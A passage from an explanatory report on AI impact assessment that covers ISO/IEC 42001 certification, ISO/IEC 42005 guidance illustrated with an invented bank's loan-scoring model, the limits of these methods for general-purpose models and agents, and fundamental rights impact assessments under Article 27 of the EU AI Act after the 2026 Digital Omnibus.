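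| A.5.5 | Assesses effects on society | The environment, the economy, government, health and safety, cultural norms |

The standard is less strict than ISMS.online, which presents several of these details as things that organisations "must" do. Under clause 6.1.3, an organisation has to consider the guidance in Annex B but may then decide to do something else. It can also omit a control from Annex A if it justifies the omission. It cannot omit clause 6.1.4, which requires it to assess effects on individuals, groups and societies. A company that declared A.5.5 unnecessary would therefore still have to assess effects on society, but with less guidance on how to do so.

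### How an assessment leads to controls

Suppose a recruitment company sells software that ranks job applicants. Its impact assessment finds that the software gives low ranks to people with gaps in their work history, many of whom had been caring for children or sick relatives. Under the standard, the company would go from this finding to a safeguard in five steps.

1. It considers the finding in its risk assessment. It judges the consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies, estimates how likely they are where it can, and sets a risk level.
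2. It compares this level with its risk criteria, which separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and decides which risks to deal with first.
3. It chooses controls. It might remove employment gaps from the data and have a recruiter read some of the low-ranked applications. It then compares its choices with Annex A to check that it has missed nothing necessary.
4. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding each one.
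5. A designated manager approves the plan and accepts the residual risk.

The statement of applicability has to reflect every risk the company identified and the controls it chose in response. A reviewer can therefore start with the harm to carers and look for the safeguard against it, or start with a safeguard and find the risk it addresses.

The first step is the weakest. The company must consider the results of its impact assessment, but the risk assessment "identifies risks that aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives". If the recruitment company's objectives are faster hiring and satisfied employers, the harm to rejected carers might not threaten either. The company could document the harm, consider it briefly and conclude that there was no risk to treat.

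This would be an ungenerous reading of the standard. The risk assessment explicitly covers consequences for individuals and societies, and the company's objectives must take account of applicable requirements, which would include discrimination law. Annex C also suggests possible objectives, such as fairness. An auditor would probably ask why a harm recorded in one document was missing from the next.

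Even on a generous reading, though, the company sets both its objectives and its risk criteria. Clause 6 defines no level of harm that every organisation must treat as unacceptable. The Dutch FRAIA is stricter because its test for serious infringements of rights applies whatever the organisation's objectives are.

### What a certification auditor examines

ISO writes standards but doesn't certify organisations against them. An organisation that wants a certificate hires and pays a certification body. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certification bodies that audit AI management systems, including what their auditors need to know about AI. These add to the general requirements in ISO/IEC 17021-1. The standard should make it harder for a firm that has only audited other systems, such as factory quality systems, to start certifying AI developers without retraining its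 staff.

A first certification audit has two stages. The auditors first read the documents, then interview staff and check samples of the records to see whether the work is done as the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between.

At the recruitment company, the auditors would look for answers to questions like these:

- Does the company have a defined process for impact assessments, and people competent to carry them out?
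- Did it assess the systems in scope, and reassess them when it planned significant changes?
- Did the risk assessment take up the results?
- Does the statement of applicability match the controls that staff really use?
- Did the right manager accept the residual risks?
- When an internal audit found a problem, did the company remove its cause?

If the company fails to meet a requirement, the auditors record a nonconformity, which it has to correct.

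The auditors can confirm that the company assessed the harm to carers, rated it "low" by its own method and had a manager approve the result. They do not test the ranking software, and they mostly do not judge whether "low" was the right rating. An auditor who knows recruitment might challenge an absurd rating, but would be judging it by the company's own criteria. A company whose harm ratings were as doubtful as IRCC's for its work permit tools could probably still be certified if it documented its reasoning and followed its own method.

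A certificate also doesn't cover systems outside its scope, and auditors see only a sample of the records for those inside it. An employer who sees that the recruitment company has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would still need to ask whether its scope includes the ranking software. If it does, the employer has reason to believe that somebody at the company is responsible for looking for harm and records what they find. The employer would need test results to learn whether the software treats carers fairly.

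### Whether a certificate satisfies the AI Act

Following ISO/IEC 42001 does not by itself establish compliance with the EU AI Act, although the work involved may help. Under the European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), a high-risk AI system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements which that standard covers. This presumption of conformity applies only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal.

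The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the presumption as shifting the burden of proof towards the public authorities. Companies don't have to use harmonised standards, but those that choose another method must be able to show that it is good enough.

ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act, indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act's final text. It is therefore outside the harmonisation work, in which a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC drafts the standards for the Act.

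The committee's first finished standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers of high-risk AI. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Article 17 requires it to have written procedures for areas including design, testing, data management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

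Digital Policy Alert, a site that tracks regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. When CEN-CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) at the end of July that "This standard changes everything", the standard had not yet been cited and so could not give a presumption of conformity.

Both standards deal with policies, responsibilities and records, so they can look alike. They differ in aim.

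| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Written for | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Organisations that provide AI systems |
| Aim | Responsible work with AI in pursuit of the organisation's objectives | Compliance with the AI Act, above all Article 17 |
| Main concern | Risks that bear on the organisation's AI objectives | High-risk systems, which can harm health, safety or fundamental rights |
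| Status under the Act | None | Harmonised standard, cited in October 2026 |

*What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026*, from the British standards body BSI, likewise focuses mainly on organisations that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the Act. The recruitment company could decide how much harm to applicants was acceptable under ISO/IEC 42001, but the Act would require it to meet legal requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight, whether or not failing to do so threatened any of its objectives.

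The wording of Article 40 leaves some doubt about the citation's effect. In the 2024 text, the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems concerns the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, which apply to the system itself. Article 17, which contains the quality management duty, is in Section 3 with the other duties of providers, so on a literal reading the presumption might not cover it. Smith, writing before the standard was final, said only that it would "hopefully" confer the presumption for Article 17. The Commission cited the standard anyway, and CEN-CENELEC present it as a clearer route to demonstrating conformity with that article, so market surveillance authorities seem unlikely to insist on the literal reading, though a court might.

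EN 18286 also covers only part of what a provider has to do. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the other standards for high-risk systems were still in development. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. It later extended the deadline to August 2025, but the two bodies missed both dates. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk AI, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

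The recruitment company could use the extra time to adapt its existing management system. Its document archive, internal audits and staff training would probably need only modest changes, but its risk criteria would need more because the company wrote them around its own objectives. EN 18286 was not written for deployers, such as an employer that only uses the software. Neither standard replaces the fundamental rights assessment that Article 27 requires of certain deployers.

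### The case for a management system

A single impact assessment can become outdated or go unused. A management system is supposed to prevent this by assigning someone to repeat the assessment, giving them a budget, and having a manager ask for the results.

A working management system should catch several of the failures in Canada and Amsterdam. Clause 6.1.2 requires a risk assessment process that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated. An internal auditor comparing the Canadian employment department's two forms would have had good grounds to ask why an answer had changed. Clause 7.5.3 requires organisations to control changes to their records, for instance by tracking versions, which could have helped Amsterdam reproduce its original bias analysis.

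The standard can also reach organisations that no assessment law covers, such as some private companies in countries without an AI law, because their customers can ask for a certificate before they buy. If companies put profit first, as Selbst expects, a certificate that wins contracts gives their sales staff a reason to want the assessments done, though not necessarily to want them done well.

### The case against it

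Critics can object that the organisation makes nearly all the important decisions itself. It chooses the scope, objectives, criteria for acceptable risk and interval between assessments, and one of its own managers accepts the residual risk. It need not consult the people who bear that risk, and Clause 6.1.4 does not require even the limited consultation that Amsterdam held with its Participation Council.

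A certification auditor is only partly the outside forum that Watkins and colleagues want. The auditor comes from outside the company and can refuse the certificate, which matters to a company whose customers demand one. But the company pays the auditor, many of the criteria come from the company's own procedures, and the public doesn't normally see the report. An applicant whom the ranking software treated unfairly has no part in the process.

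The method also creates a market for paperwork, as Watkins and colleagues found with older kinds of assessment. ISMS.online offers templates and checklists for documenting impact assessments. These may help a small firm with no specialist, but they also make it easier to fill every box with general statements. An auditor with limited time may find it hard to tell the resulting document from a carefully considered one.

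Another objection is about who writes the standards. Decisions about acceptable risks to people's rights are partly political, and standards committees consist of experts who join through national standards bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the AI Act's harmonised standards are developed. The European Commission's reply describes the group's concern as the transparency and inclusiveness of the process. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

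That request is about European standards with legal effect, so it doesn't directly concern ISO/IEC 42001. But ISO/IEC 42001 raises a milder version of the same problem, because experts from national bodies write it too and ISO sells the text. Someone who wants to know what a certified company has promised to do may have to buy the standard.

The objections about control seem more serious to me, because better auditors would not remove them. A company could follow the standard exactly and still accept a risk that the people affected would have refused.

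### Evidence on uptake

There is little evidence on how many organisations use the standard or what effect it has. India adopted it as a national standard in 2024 and Slovenia did so in November 2025, but national adoption does not indicate how many organisations follow it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has published an account of how one company, StackAware, built its management system and met the clauses on risk and impact assessment. The account is a useful example for other firms, but it cannot establish what certification usually involves because it covers a single success that an industry body chose to publicise.

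A count of certificates would measure demand for certification, not whether certified organisations do less harm. To study harm, researchers could compare the impact assessments of certified and uncertified organisations, or the complaints each group receives about similar products. They would need the organisations' cooperation, because the standard doesn't require anyone to publish assessments or complaints.

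## ISO/IEC 42005: what a completed assessment contains

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess how its AI affects people but largely doesn't specify what the assessment should contain. Its controls on impact assessment don't list risk categories, according to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), so an evaluator has to find a list elsewhere. In May 2025, ISO and IEC filled part of this gap with *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), better known as ISO/IEC 42005, which covers how to run an assessment and what to write down. The standard is 39 pages long and costs 181 Swiss francs.

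ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, so no organisation can get a certificate for following it. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes it as a method for working out how a single AI system affects people, society and the environment. A law firm's summary, CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, lists "key requirements", but these are recommendations. The clause on the process in the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), offers "possible elements" that an organisation can consider.

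### How it supports ISO/IEC 42001

A company can use ISO/IEC 42005 or another method to meet clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001. According to CMS, Annex A of ISO/IEC 42005 matches the provisions of ISO/IEC 42001 with the relevant parts of the guidance. A certification auditor could therefore compare a company's assessment with a published list of fields, though a missing field would not in itself break any requirement.

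Annex B separates impact assessment from risk management. According to the British trade association techUK, an impact assessment identifies foreseeable effects, while a risk assessment sets strategies for dealing with them. A bank's impact assessment might record that an applicant who is wrongly refused a loan cannot replace the car she drives to work. Its risk assessment would cover what the bank does to prevent such refusals.

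Annex D helps an organisation coordinate the assessment with others it already does, such as privacy, security, human rights and financial assessments. CMS suggests putting one person in charge of this and keeping all the documents in one place, so that the privacy and AI teams don't write separate descriptions of the same data.

It is less clear why a company would do an assessment. CMS expects the standard to help firms win tenders and show regulators that they took care. techUK is less confident, noting that these assessments are hard to tie to commercial need and that firms often misunderstand and fear human rights.

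ISO/IEC 42005 has no legal status under the EU AI Act. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) consider it closer in spirit to the Act's concern with fundamental rights than ISO/IEC 42001 is. They leave open whether it could partly bridge the gap between ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act.

### The recommended process

Eastmere Bank wants to score personal loan applications with a model it bought from a software firm. The bank and all the details about it in this section are invented.

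Eastmere first has to decide whether the assessment covers the whole system or one component that people use directly, such as the page that explains a refusal. The bank should also describe its own role. It knows its applicants but depends on the software firm for information about how the model works.

ISO (2025) recommends assessments throughout a system's life, from design to monitoring after release. The organisation chooses how often to do them. The final draft also lists changes that should make it consider a reassessment, including:

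- a new intended use or new users
- different data, or a change in the system's performance
- new laws or contracts
- a move into another country or sector.

The organisation should finish the reassessment before it makes the change, so Eastmere would have to reassess the model before using it for mortgages. But some changes come without notice. A recession could suddenly make old repayment records misleading, and the bank would find out only by monitoring its results.

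An organisation may reserve full assessments for high-risk systems if it writes down what makes a system high-risk. It can use a shorter form to sort its systems, similar to New Zealand's screening step.

The organisation should also set thresholds for sensitive uses, which can have a significant adverse impact on people, and restricted uses, which are limited by laws, company policies or contracts. Credit scoring is both, because a refusal can do serious harm and the AI Act classes creditworthiness assessment as high-risk. CMS adds that the organisation should base its thresholds on the law, ethical frameworks, the expectations of interested parties and the state of the art, and should document what happens when a use crosses one. Eastmere might send every sensitive use to its risk committee.

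Someone has to be responsible for setting the scope, finding staff and money, contacting interested parties and reporting the results. The final draft's examples of possible contributors include researchers, marketing and security staff, lawyers and labour representatives. Nearly all of them work for the organisation. CMS says a good assessment also involves affected people, including vulnerable groups, but the guidance gives them far less standing than the Ada Lovelace Institute's patient panel has.

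The organisation should have rules on who approves an assessment, when it needs outside validation, and how often someone reviews it. It should also decide what to report to outsiders and which sensitive details to withhold.

### Describing the system

The first half of the document describes the system and its surroundings. Eastmere's entries might look like this.

| Field | Eastmere's entry |
|---|---|
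| Description and capabilities | Estimates how likely an applicant is to miss three payments in the first year |
| Purpose | Faster decisions and fewer bad loans |
| Intended use | Personal loans of up to €15,000; a loan officer makes every refusal |
| Unintended uses | Mortgages; choosing which customers to offer an expensive credit card |
| Data | 180,000 loans made between 2017 and 2024; no repayment records for people the bank turned down |
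| Algorithm and model | Decision trees built by the software firm; the bank has test results but not the code |
| Deployment environment | The bank's website and 60 branches in one country; forms in two languages |
| Directly affected | Applicants and joint applicants |
| Other interested parties | Applicants' partners and children, guarantors, loan officers, debt advice charities |

The purpose is what the bank wants to achieve, and the intended use is the job the system was designed to do. The distinction matters because the same purpose could justify many other uses. For example, "fewer bad loans" would also fit mortgages, but the model was not trained on mortgages.

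The entry under data records that the model was trained only on people whom Eastmere had approved. If the bank used to refuse good applicants from some neighbourhood, the data contain few of them and cannot show that they would have repaid. An entry of only "180,000 records, checked for errors" would omit this limitation.

### Finding the affected people

The list of interested parties limits the rest of the assessment, because a harm to someone who isn't on the list may never be recorded. A separate ISO/IEC report on beneficial AI sorts stakeholders into those who make a system, those who use it and those who are affected by it. Eastmere would have little trouble listing the first two groups, since it has contracts with most of the people in them.

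The bank can find the third group by tracing who else a lending decision affects. For example, an applicant wants a loan for a car. Her partner and children, who may never have dealt with Eastmere, would also use the car. If the bank approves a loan she can't afford, her brother, who guaranteed it, may have to repay it. None of these relatives would appear on a list of customers or users.

Another way to identify affected people is to change one part of the use and check who would then be affected. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes a use by its purpose, the organisation deploying it, the people subject to it, the technical capability and the field. If a landlord obtained Eastmere's scores, the capability would be the same but the people affected would be tenants. The earlier *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) also includes anyone with authority over the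 use, so Eastmere would add its regulator.

Microsoft's template makes gaps easy to see. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes a table with a row for each stakeholder, where assessors consider the benefits and harms each might experience. An empty cell beside "guarantors" would at least prompt a question. A bank's own staff could still leave out the row, which is a reason to show the list of stakeholders to a debt advice charity before filling in the rest.

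### Benefits, harms and measures

The second half of the document covers the system's effects. ISO/IEC 42005 groups benefits and harms under eight headings: accountability, transparency, fairness and discrimination, privacy, reliability, safety, explainability, and environmental impact. Annex C contains a taxonomy that assessors can use to look for benefits and harms under similar headings, including security. The organisation should also judge the size and likelihood of each effect.

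Most of these eight headings name qualities of a system, and none covers the loss of a home, a job or the means to challenge a decision. Assessors therefore have to work out for themselves how an unreliable score affects a family. Eastmere could do this by combining the headings with the guidance on impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001, which covers people's legal position, life opportunities and well-being. Nannini and colleagues also criticise the taxonomy for being based on an organisation's objectives rather than on ways to reduce harm from a particular intended purpose.

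It also helps to ask where a harm begins. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents, separates harms that arise in the system's own outputs, in people's use of it, and in wider systems such as markets. For Eastmere, these could be a wrong score, a loan officer who trusts the score too much, and a market in which several banks use the same model. The last is easy to overlook. An applicant whom Eastmere refuses can try another bank, but a bank with the same model would probably refuse her too, so the refusal may be harder to reverse than Eastmere assumes.

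The assessment has separate fields for failures, where the system does not work as it should, and for misuse. The final draft defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the developer or provider did not intend but that can result from the "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". This would clearly cover loan officers who cheat. A criminal who applies in someone else's name is harder to classify because he is hardly an intended user, but the bank should include him somewhere in the assessment.

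*Whose Risks Count?* codes harms by the use that led to them, regardless of whether the system worked, because a system can work perfectly and still be misused. The same test would help Eastmere decide which field to use.

The final part covers measures to address both harms and benefits. Eastmere gives each one an owner and a review date.

| Effect | Measure | Owner | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|
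| Benefit: people who have never borrowed but always paid their rent can get loans that the old rules denied them | Count these loans and how many borrowers fall behind | Head of lending | 1 June 2027 |
| Harm (fairness): recent immigrants who could repay get low scores because they have a short address history | A loan officer reviews each of these low scores and accepts rent receipts as evidence | Head of lending | 1 March 2027 |
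| Harm (reliability): the model misses a recent drop in income, and the borrower or guarantor ends up in debt | Check the latest payslips before lending | Head of credit risk | 1 June 2027 |
| Failure: a data supplier's service breaks down, and the software treats missing debts as no debts | Stop scoring until the data return | Head of IT | 1 March 2027 |
| Misuse: staff with sales targets enter higher and higher incomes until the applicant passes | Record every change and require a supervisor's approval for the second | Head of branches | 1 March 2027 |

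The review for recent immigrants only works if loan officers have time for it and sometimes disagree with the model's scores. By March, the head of lending should know how many low scores the officers reviewed and how many they overturned. If they overturned none, either the scores were right or the officers were accepting them without question. The bank would need to check some of the files to find out which.

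Annex E contains a template that organisations can adapt. Its headings follow the same order as the fields above, from system information to misuse, but measures have no heading of their own. An organisation that copies the template should make sure it has a place to record measures, and should add the owner and date if they are missing. Otherwise the assessment could list harms without making anyone responsible for addressing them.

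### Why general-purpose models and agents don't fit

The form suits Eastmere's model because the model has one intended use. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot know whether a customer will use it to translate a letter, write software or summarise medical notes. The field for intended use then becomes either very vague or very long, and the list of affected people also grows.

Testing has the same problem. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that evaluators of a task-specific system can define its inputs and measure how well it does its job. With a general-purpose model, they test broad qualities such as reasoning or bias. Eastmere would learn little from a good reasoning score about who might wrongly be denied a loan.

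What counts as a use can even be unclear. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) gives the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could be described as anything from "social media" to "next-token prediction", the model's basic operation of predicting the next piece of text. The assessment would cover most of society under the first description and nobody under the second.

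A product's label is also not enough to determine whether it is general-purpose. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers general-purpose agents and excludes those limited to one field, such as coding. But it includes Claude Code, which Anthropic advertises as a coding agent, because the product can do general-purpose tasks by writing code.

Agents are even harder to assess. An agent is an AI system that plans a series of steps and carries them out with tools such as email, databases or web browsers, without a person approving each step. Who it affects depends on which steps it takes. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) warns that general-purpose agents may behave unexpectedly when people use them in settings nobody anticipated.

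If Eastmere replaced its loan model with an agent that handles the whole application, that agent might pass the income check to a second agent, run by another company, which emails the applicant's employer. Her manager would then know that she needs money. The bank's assessment covers loan decisions, so it would probably not mention the manager or the email. Nannini and colleagues call affected parties like the manager "recursive", because each agent that receives part of the work can add more. They found no method in ISO/IEC 42005 for combining the agents' separate effects into one assessment.

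The bank also could not test everything the agent might do. An agent that takes *n* steps with *k* tools has up to *kⁿ* possible sequences, so ten tools and five steps allow up to 100,000.

### What the standard offers for them

Under ISO/IEC 42005, a model developer can state that it supplies only the model, assess what it knows, and leave each customer to assess its own use. Assessors can record the more likely unexpected uses in the fields for unintended use and misuse. When a system consists of several connected AI systems, the organisation should consider whether to assess them together. A change to one part can require a new assessment.

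These provisions work best when the parts are known in advance. Eastmere could assess two agents together if it had chosen both, but not if the first agent picked the second while running. The definition of foreseeable misuse also concerns how users behave, but an agent may do something that neither its user nor its developer wanted. The bank could record this as a failure only if somebody had thought of it beforehand.

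As of April 2026, the committee that wrote the standard had announced no separate project on AI agents that Nannini and colleagues knew of. They mention Singapore's framework for agents, the first national one, which begins by setting limits on the risks.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

One approach is to narrow the system's use again. Under draft European Commission guidelines described in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits the intended purpose and excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. Nannini and colleagues doubt that a general disclaimer would be enough if customers could still easily use the product for recruitment or lending. They want the software to block the excluded uses. This would make the form usable, but the system would lose some of the flexibility people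 buy it for.

Nannini and colleagues also propose an inventory of every external action an agent can take, all the data it can reach, the systems it connects to and the people whose rights it can affect. The inventory for Eastmere's agent would include "sends emails to employers", and someone would have to ask who reads those emails. The inventory is mainly meant to identify which laws apply, so the bank would still have to judge the harm. Nannini and colleagues also propose saving regular records of an agent's tools, memory and rules, and reassessing the agent when its behaviour drifts past a set limit.

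*AI-GRACE* (2026) keeps the assessment tied to a use case but adds the information needed to assess an agent. Its minimum record includes the affected parties, workflow, tools, permitted actions, exclusions, owners, and the dates or events that trigger a review. It also includes a comparator, the alternative the agent is judged against. Eastmere could compare the agent with its current loan officers to avoid crediting it with benefits the bank already has.

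The template in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concentrates on authority. An organisation fills it in before deployment and again whenever an agent's authority changes. The completed template shows who gave the agent each permission and whether an agent that hands over work ever passes on more authority than it has. The answers need evidence, such as logs. For agents, a change of authority is a better trigger for reassessment than a change of intended use. If Eastmere let its agent send emails, the intended use would still be "processing loan applications", but the agent could now send an email that embarrasses someone in front of her boss.

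Permissions can't replace the list of people, though. The email to the employer might be authorised and logged, and pass every check in the template. Eastmere would catch the problem only by filling in the older fields for each permitted action: who learns or loses something, how badly it could hurt them, and what the bank will do about it. For this action, the bank could simply ask the applicant first or accept a payslip instead.

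## Article 27 of the EU AI Act: the duty to assess fundamental rights

Eastmere Bank could choose whether to follow ISO/IEC 42005. If the bank operates in the EU and buys a newly developed credit-scoring system in 2028, Article 27 of the AI Act will require it to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before using the system. The assessment concerns the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as human dignity, respect for private life and protection from discrimination.

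The duty starts on 2 December 2027, so no organisation has yet had to complete an assessment under it. In July 2026 the EU postponed the start date and rewrote two of the article's five paragraphs. The amended text is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

### Who has to assess

The duty falls on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their own work. How much they must assess depends on the type of organisation.

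- Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must assess nearly every system in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list covers biometrics, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. It also includes critical infrastructure such as water supply and road traffic, but Article 27 exempts those systems.
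- All other deployers have to assess only AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, or that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance.

An EU country with a visa triage system like Canada's would have to assess it, because Annex III includes AI that helps officials examine visa applications. The duty would probably also apply to a model like Amsterdam's Smart Check, since the annex also includes AI that evaluates eligibility for public benefits.

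"Private entities providing public services" is a loose category. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its start, help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own. Recital 96, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces beside the article, gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples. A private hospital should therefore expect to do assessments. A private employment agency with a government contract is harder to classify.

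Article 27 does not apply to most private employers. Software that filters job applications is high-risk whoever uses it, but a city council must assess its effect on rights and a supermarket chain need not, even if both use the same product and an unfair rejection would hurt the applicant just as much. Under Article 26, the chain must still have competent people oversee the software, tell applicants that it is using the software on them, and inform workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI in the workplace.

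The duty also does not apply to car insurers, to banks that use AI only to detect fraud, or to organisations whose AI is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift.

A provider can also take a system out of Article 27 by itself concluding, under Article 6(3), that a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk. Nobody who uses the system then has to assess it. The provider must still register the system in an EU database, but since July 2026 it no longer has to give its reasons or list the countries where the system is available. European Digital Rights and eight other civil society groups object in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that this makes it harder to check whether companies classify their systems correctly.

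### The six required elements

Suppose Eastmere introduces its new system in January 2028. Article 27 requires six things in the assessment, and the bank's answers might look like this.

| Point | What the deployer describes | Eastmere's entry |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The process in which it will use the system | The system scores each application for a personal loan, and a loan officer makes every refusal |
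| (b) | How long and how often it will use the system | About 200 applications a day for three years |
| (c) | The people and groups likely to be affected | Applicants, guarantors, applicants' families; recent immigrants in particular |
| (d) | The specific risks of harm to them | Immigrants who could repay get low scores because they have a short address history |
| (e) | How it will carry out human oversight, following the provider's instructions | Trained officers can override a score and must record why |
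| (f) | What it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | The head of lending can suspend scoring; a separate team reopens disputed refusals |

This list is shorter than the one in ISO/IEC 42005 and has no entry for benefits, misuse or the quality of the training data. Unlike officials completing the Australian assessment, the deployer doesn't have to explain why it needs AI or consider an alternative.

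Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to rate the risks or to abandon the system above a certain level of risk. Under the Dutch FRAIA, a team must rethink its plans if it cannot justify a serious infringement of a right. Under Article 27 alone, Eastmere could describe a grave risk of discrimination, explain how it would handle complaints, and then use the system anyway, although discrimination law might still prohibit this.

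Point (f) covers what the deployer does after something has gone wrong. The examples in recital 96 include complaint handling and redress, which matter a great deal to someone unfairly refused a loan. But a deployer could satisfy point (f) with a good complaints procedure and no plan to prevent the harm, and many of the people harmed would never complain.

Article 26 provides some of the prevention. Deployers must monitor the system and make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative. If a deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. This duty could apply to a risk the deployer finds during the assessment, though the article places it among the rules on monitoring.

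### Consultation is optional

Article 27 doesn't require a deployer to consult the people whose rights it is assessing. Only recital 96 mentions consultation, stating that where appropriate, particularly in the public sector, deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders" such as representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations.

Because this is only a recital, a deployer that consulted nobody would still comply. The recital describes these groups as helping to collect information and design measures, but does not mention that they might oppose the system altogether, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did.

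Article 27 leaves consultation optional, so affected people depend on the goodwill of the organisation that wants to use the system. This has a practical advantage, since a small municipality might use a dozen high-risk systems, and compulsory meetings about each one could easily become a formality. But the legislators could have required consultation for the most intrusive uses, or required deployers to explain why they had consulted nobody.

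### First use, updates and notification

The deployer must finish the assessment before deploying the system. The duty applies to the first use, and in similar cases the deployer can rely on an earlier assessment or one done by the provider. A university that has assessed admissions software for its law faculty might reuse most of the document for its medical faculty.

Relying on the provider's assessment is more questionable. According to recital 93, deployers are best placed to understand how they will use a system and whom it is likely to affect. A provider could supply the same finished assessment with every sale, but it wouldn't know who handles complaints at a particular bank or whether the bank's loan officers have time to question a score. A careful deployer would therefore have to write those parts itself.

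Under Article 27, a deployer must update the information if it "considers" that one of the six elements has changed or is out of date. Eastmere would have to do so if it noticed, for example, that officers had stopped overriding scores. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, Article 27 doesn't require reviews at planned intervals, so Eastmere decides how often to check.

Once the assessment is complete, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The deployer submits the results on an AI Office template that so far exists only as a draft. It does not need the authority's approval, and Article 27 sets no waiting period before the system can be used. The deployer may be exempt from notifying the authority if the authority has allowed early use of the system for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health.

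### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The amendments come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The European Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for high-risk systems in Annex III would have begun. Those duties will now begin 16 months later than planned. Besides the late standards, the Parliament and the Council cited late guidance and delays in setting up the national authorities as reasons for the delay.

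The Omnibus changed how Article 27 relates to the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which many deployers will have to carry out as well as the fundamental rights assessment. It did not change the six elements or the list of deployers.

Under the old paragraph 4, if a DPIA already met one of the obligations in Article 27, the FRIA had to "complement" it. This suggested that the deployer did not have to do the same work twice, but left it unclear whether the FRIA had to repeat the DPIA's contents. Under the new paragraph 4, the deployer may refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy the relevant parts into the FRIA. The old paragraph 5 required the AI Office to develop a template questionnaire. The new one adds that the template must leave room for such references and copied passages where relevant.

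A deployer can rely on its DPIA only for the obligations that the DPIA already meets, and it must meet the rest separately. If Eastmere's DPIA describes how an application moves through the bank, the FRIA can refer to that description for point (a), but the bank must still consider guarantors in the FRIA if the DPIA doesn't cover them.

Article 27 requires the deployer to send the completed template to the authority, but does not expressly require it to attach the DPIA. If the deployer writes "see section 4 of the DPIA" instead of copying the relevant passage, an official may have to ask for the DPIA to read the answer.

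### How civil society and industry judged the change

EDRi and its partners opposed the Omnibus as a whole but welcomed that it kept the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). They accept cross-references between the FRIA and the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) where the two actually cover the same material, but they worry that deployers will declare the DPIA sufficient and never do a proper FRIA.

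There are good reasons to keep the fundamental rights impact assessment separate from the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). A DPIA concerns risks that arise from processing personal data. In principle it should consider all fundamental rights, but according to EDRi, most organisations concentrate on data security. Some harms have little to do with personal data and come from the automation itself or the design of the system. For example, a city might assign children to schools with software that uses accurate, well-protected data. The software could still send a disabled child to a school she can't easily reach, and her parents might find nobody at the city who can change the decision.

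The European Center for Not-for-profit Law (ECNL), one of the groups behind the joint position, was less worried about this change in its own article, *AI Omnibus* (2026). Its guide to FRIAs had recommended cross-references. It was more concerned about the risk during the negotiations that DPIAs would in effect replace FRIAs.

According to ECNL, some industry actors wanted to remove the FRIA requirement altogether, and EDRi describes industry pressure to remove or replace it. Both organisations oppose that idea, and neither account includes the companies' reasons. One plausible reason is duplication, because a bank would describe the same applicants and much of the same process in both documents. Cross-references address that complaint with little downside, as long as the authorities check that the cited sections contain real answers.

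### Systems already in use

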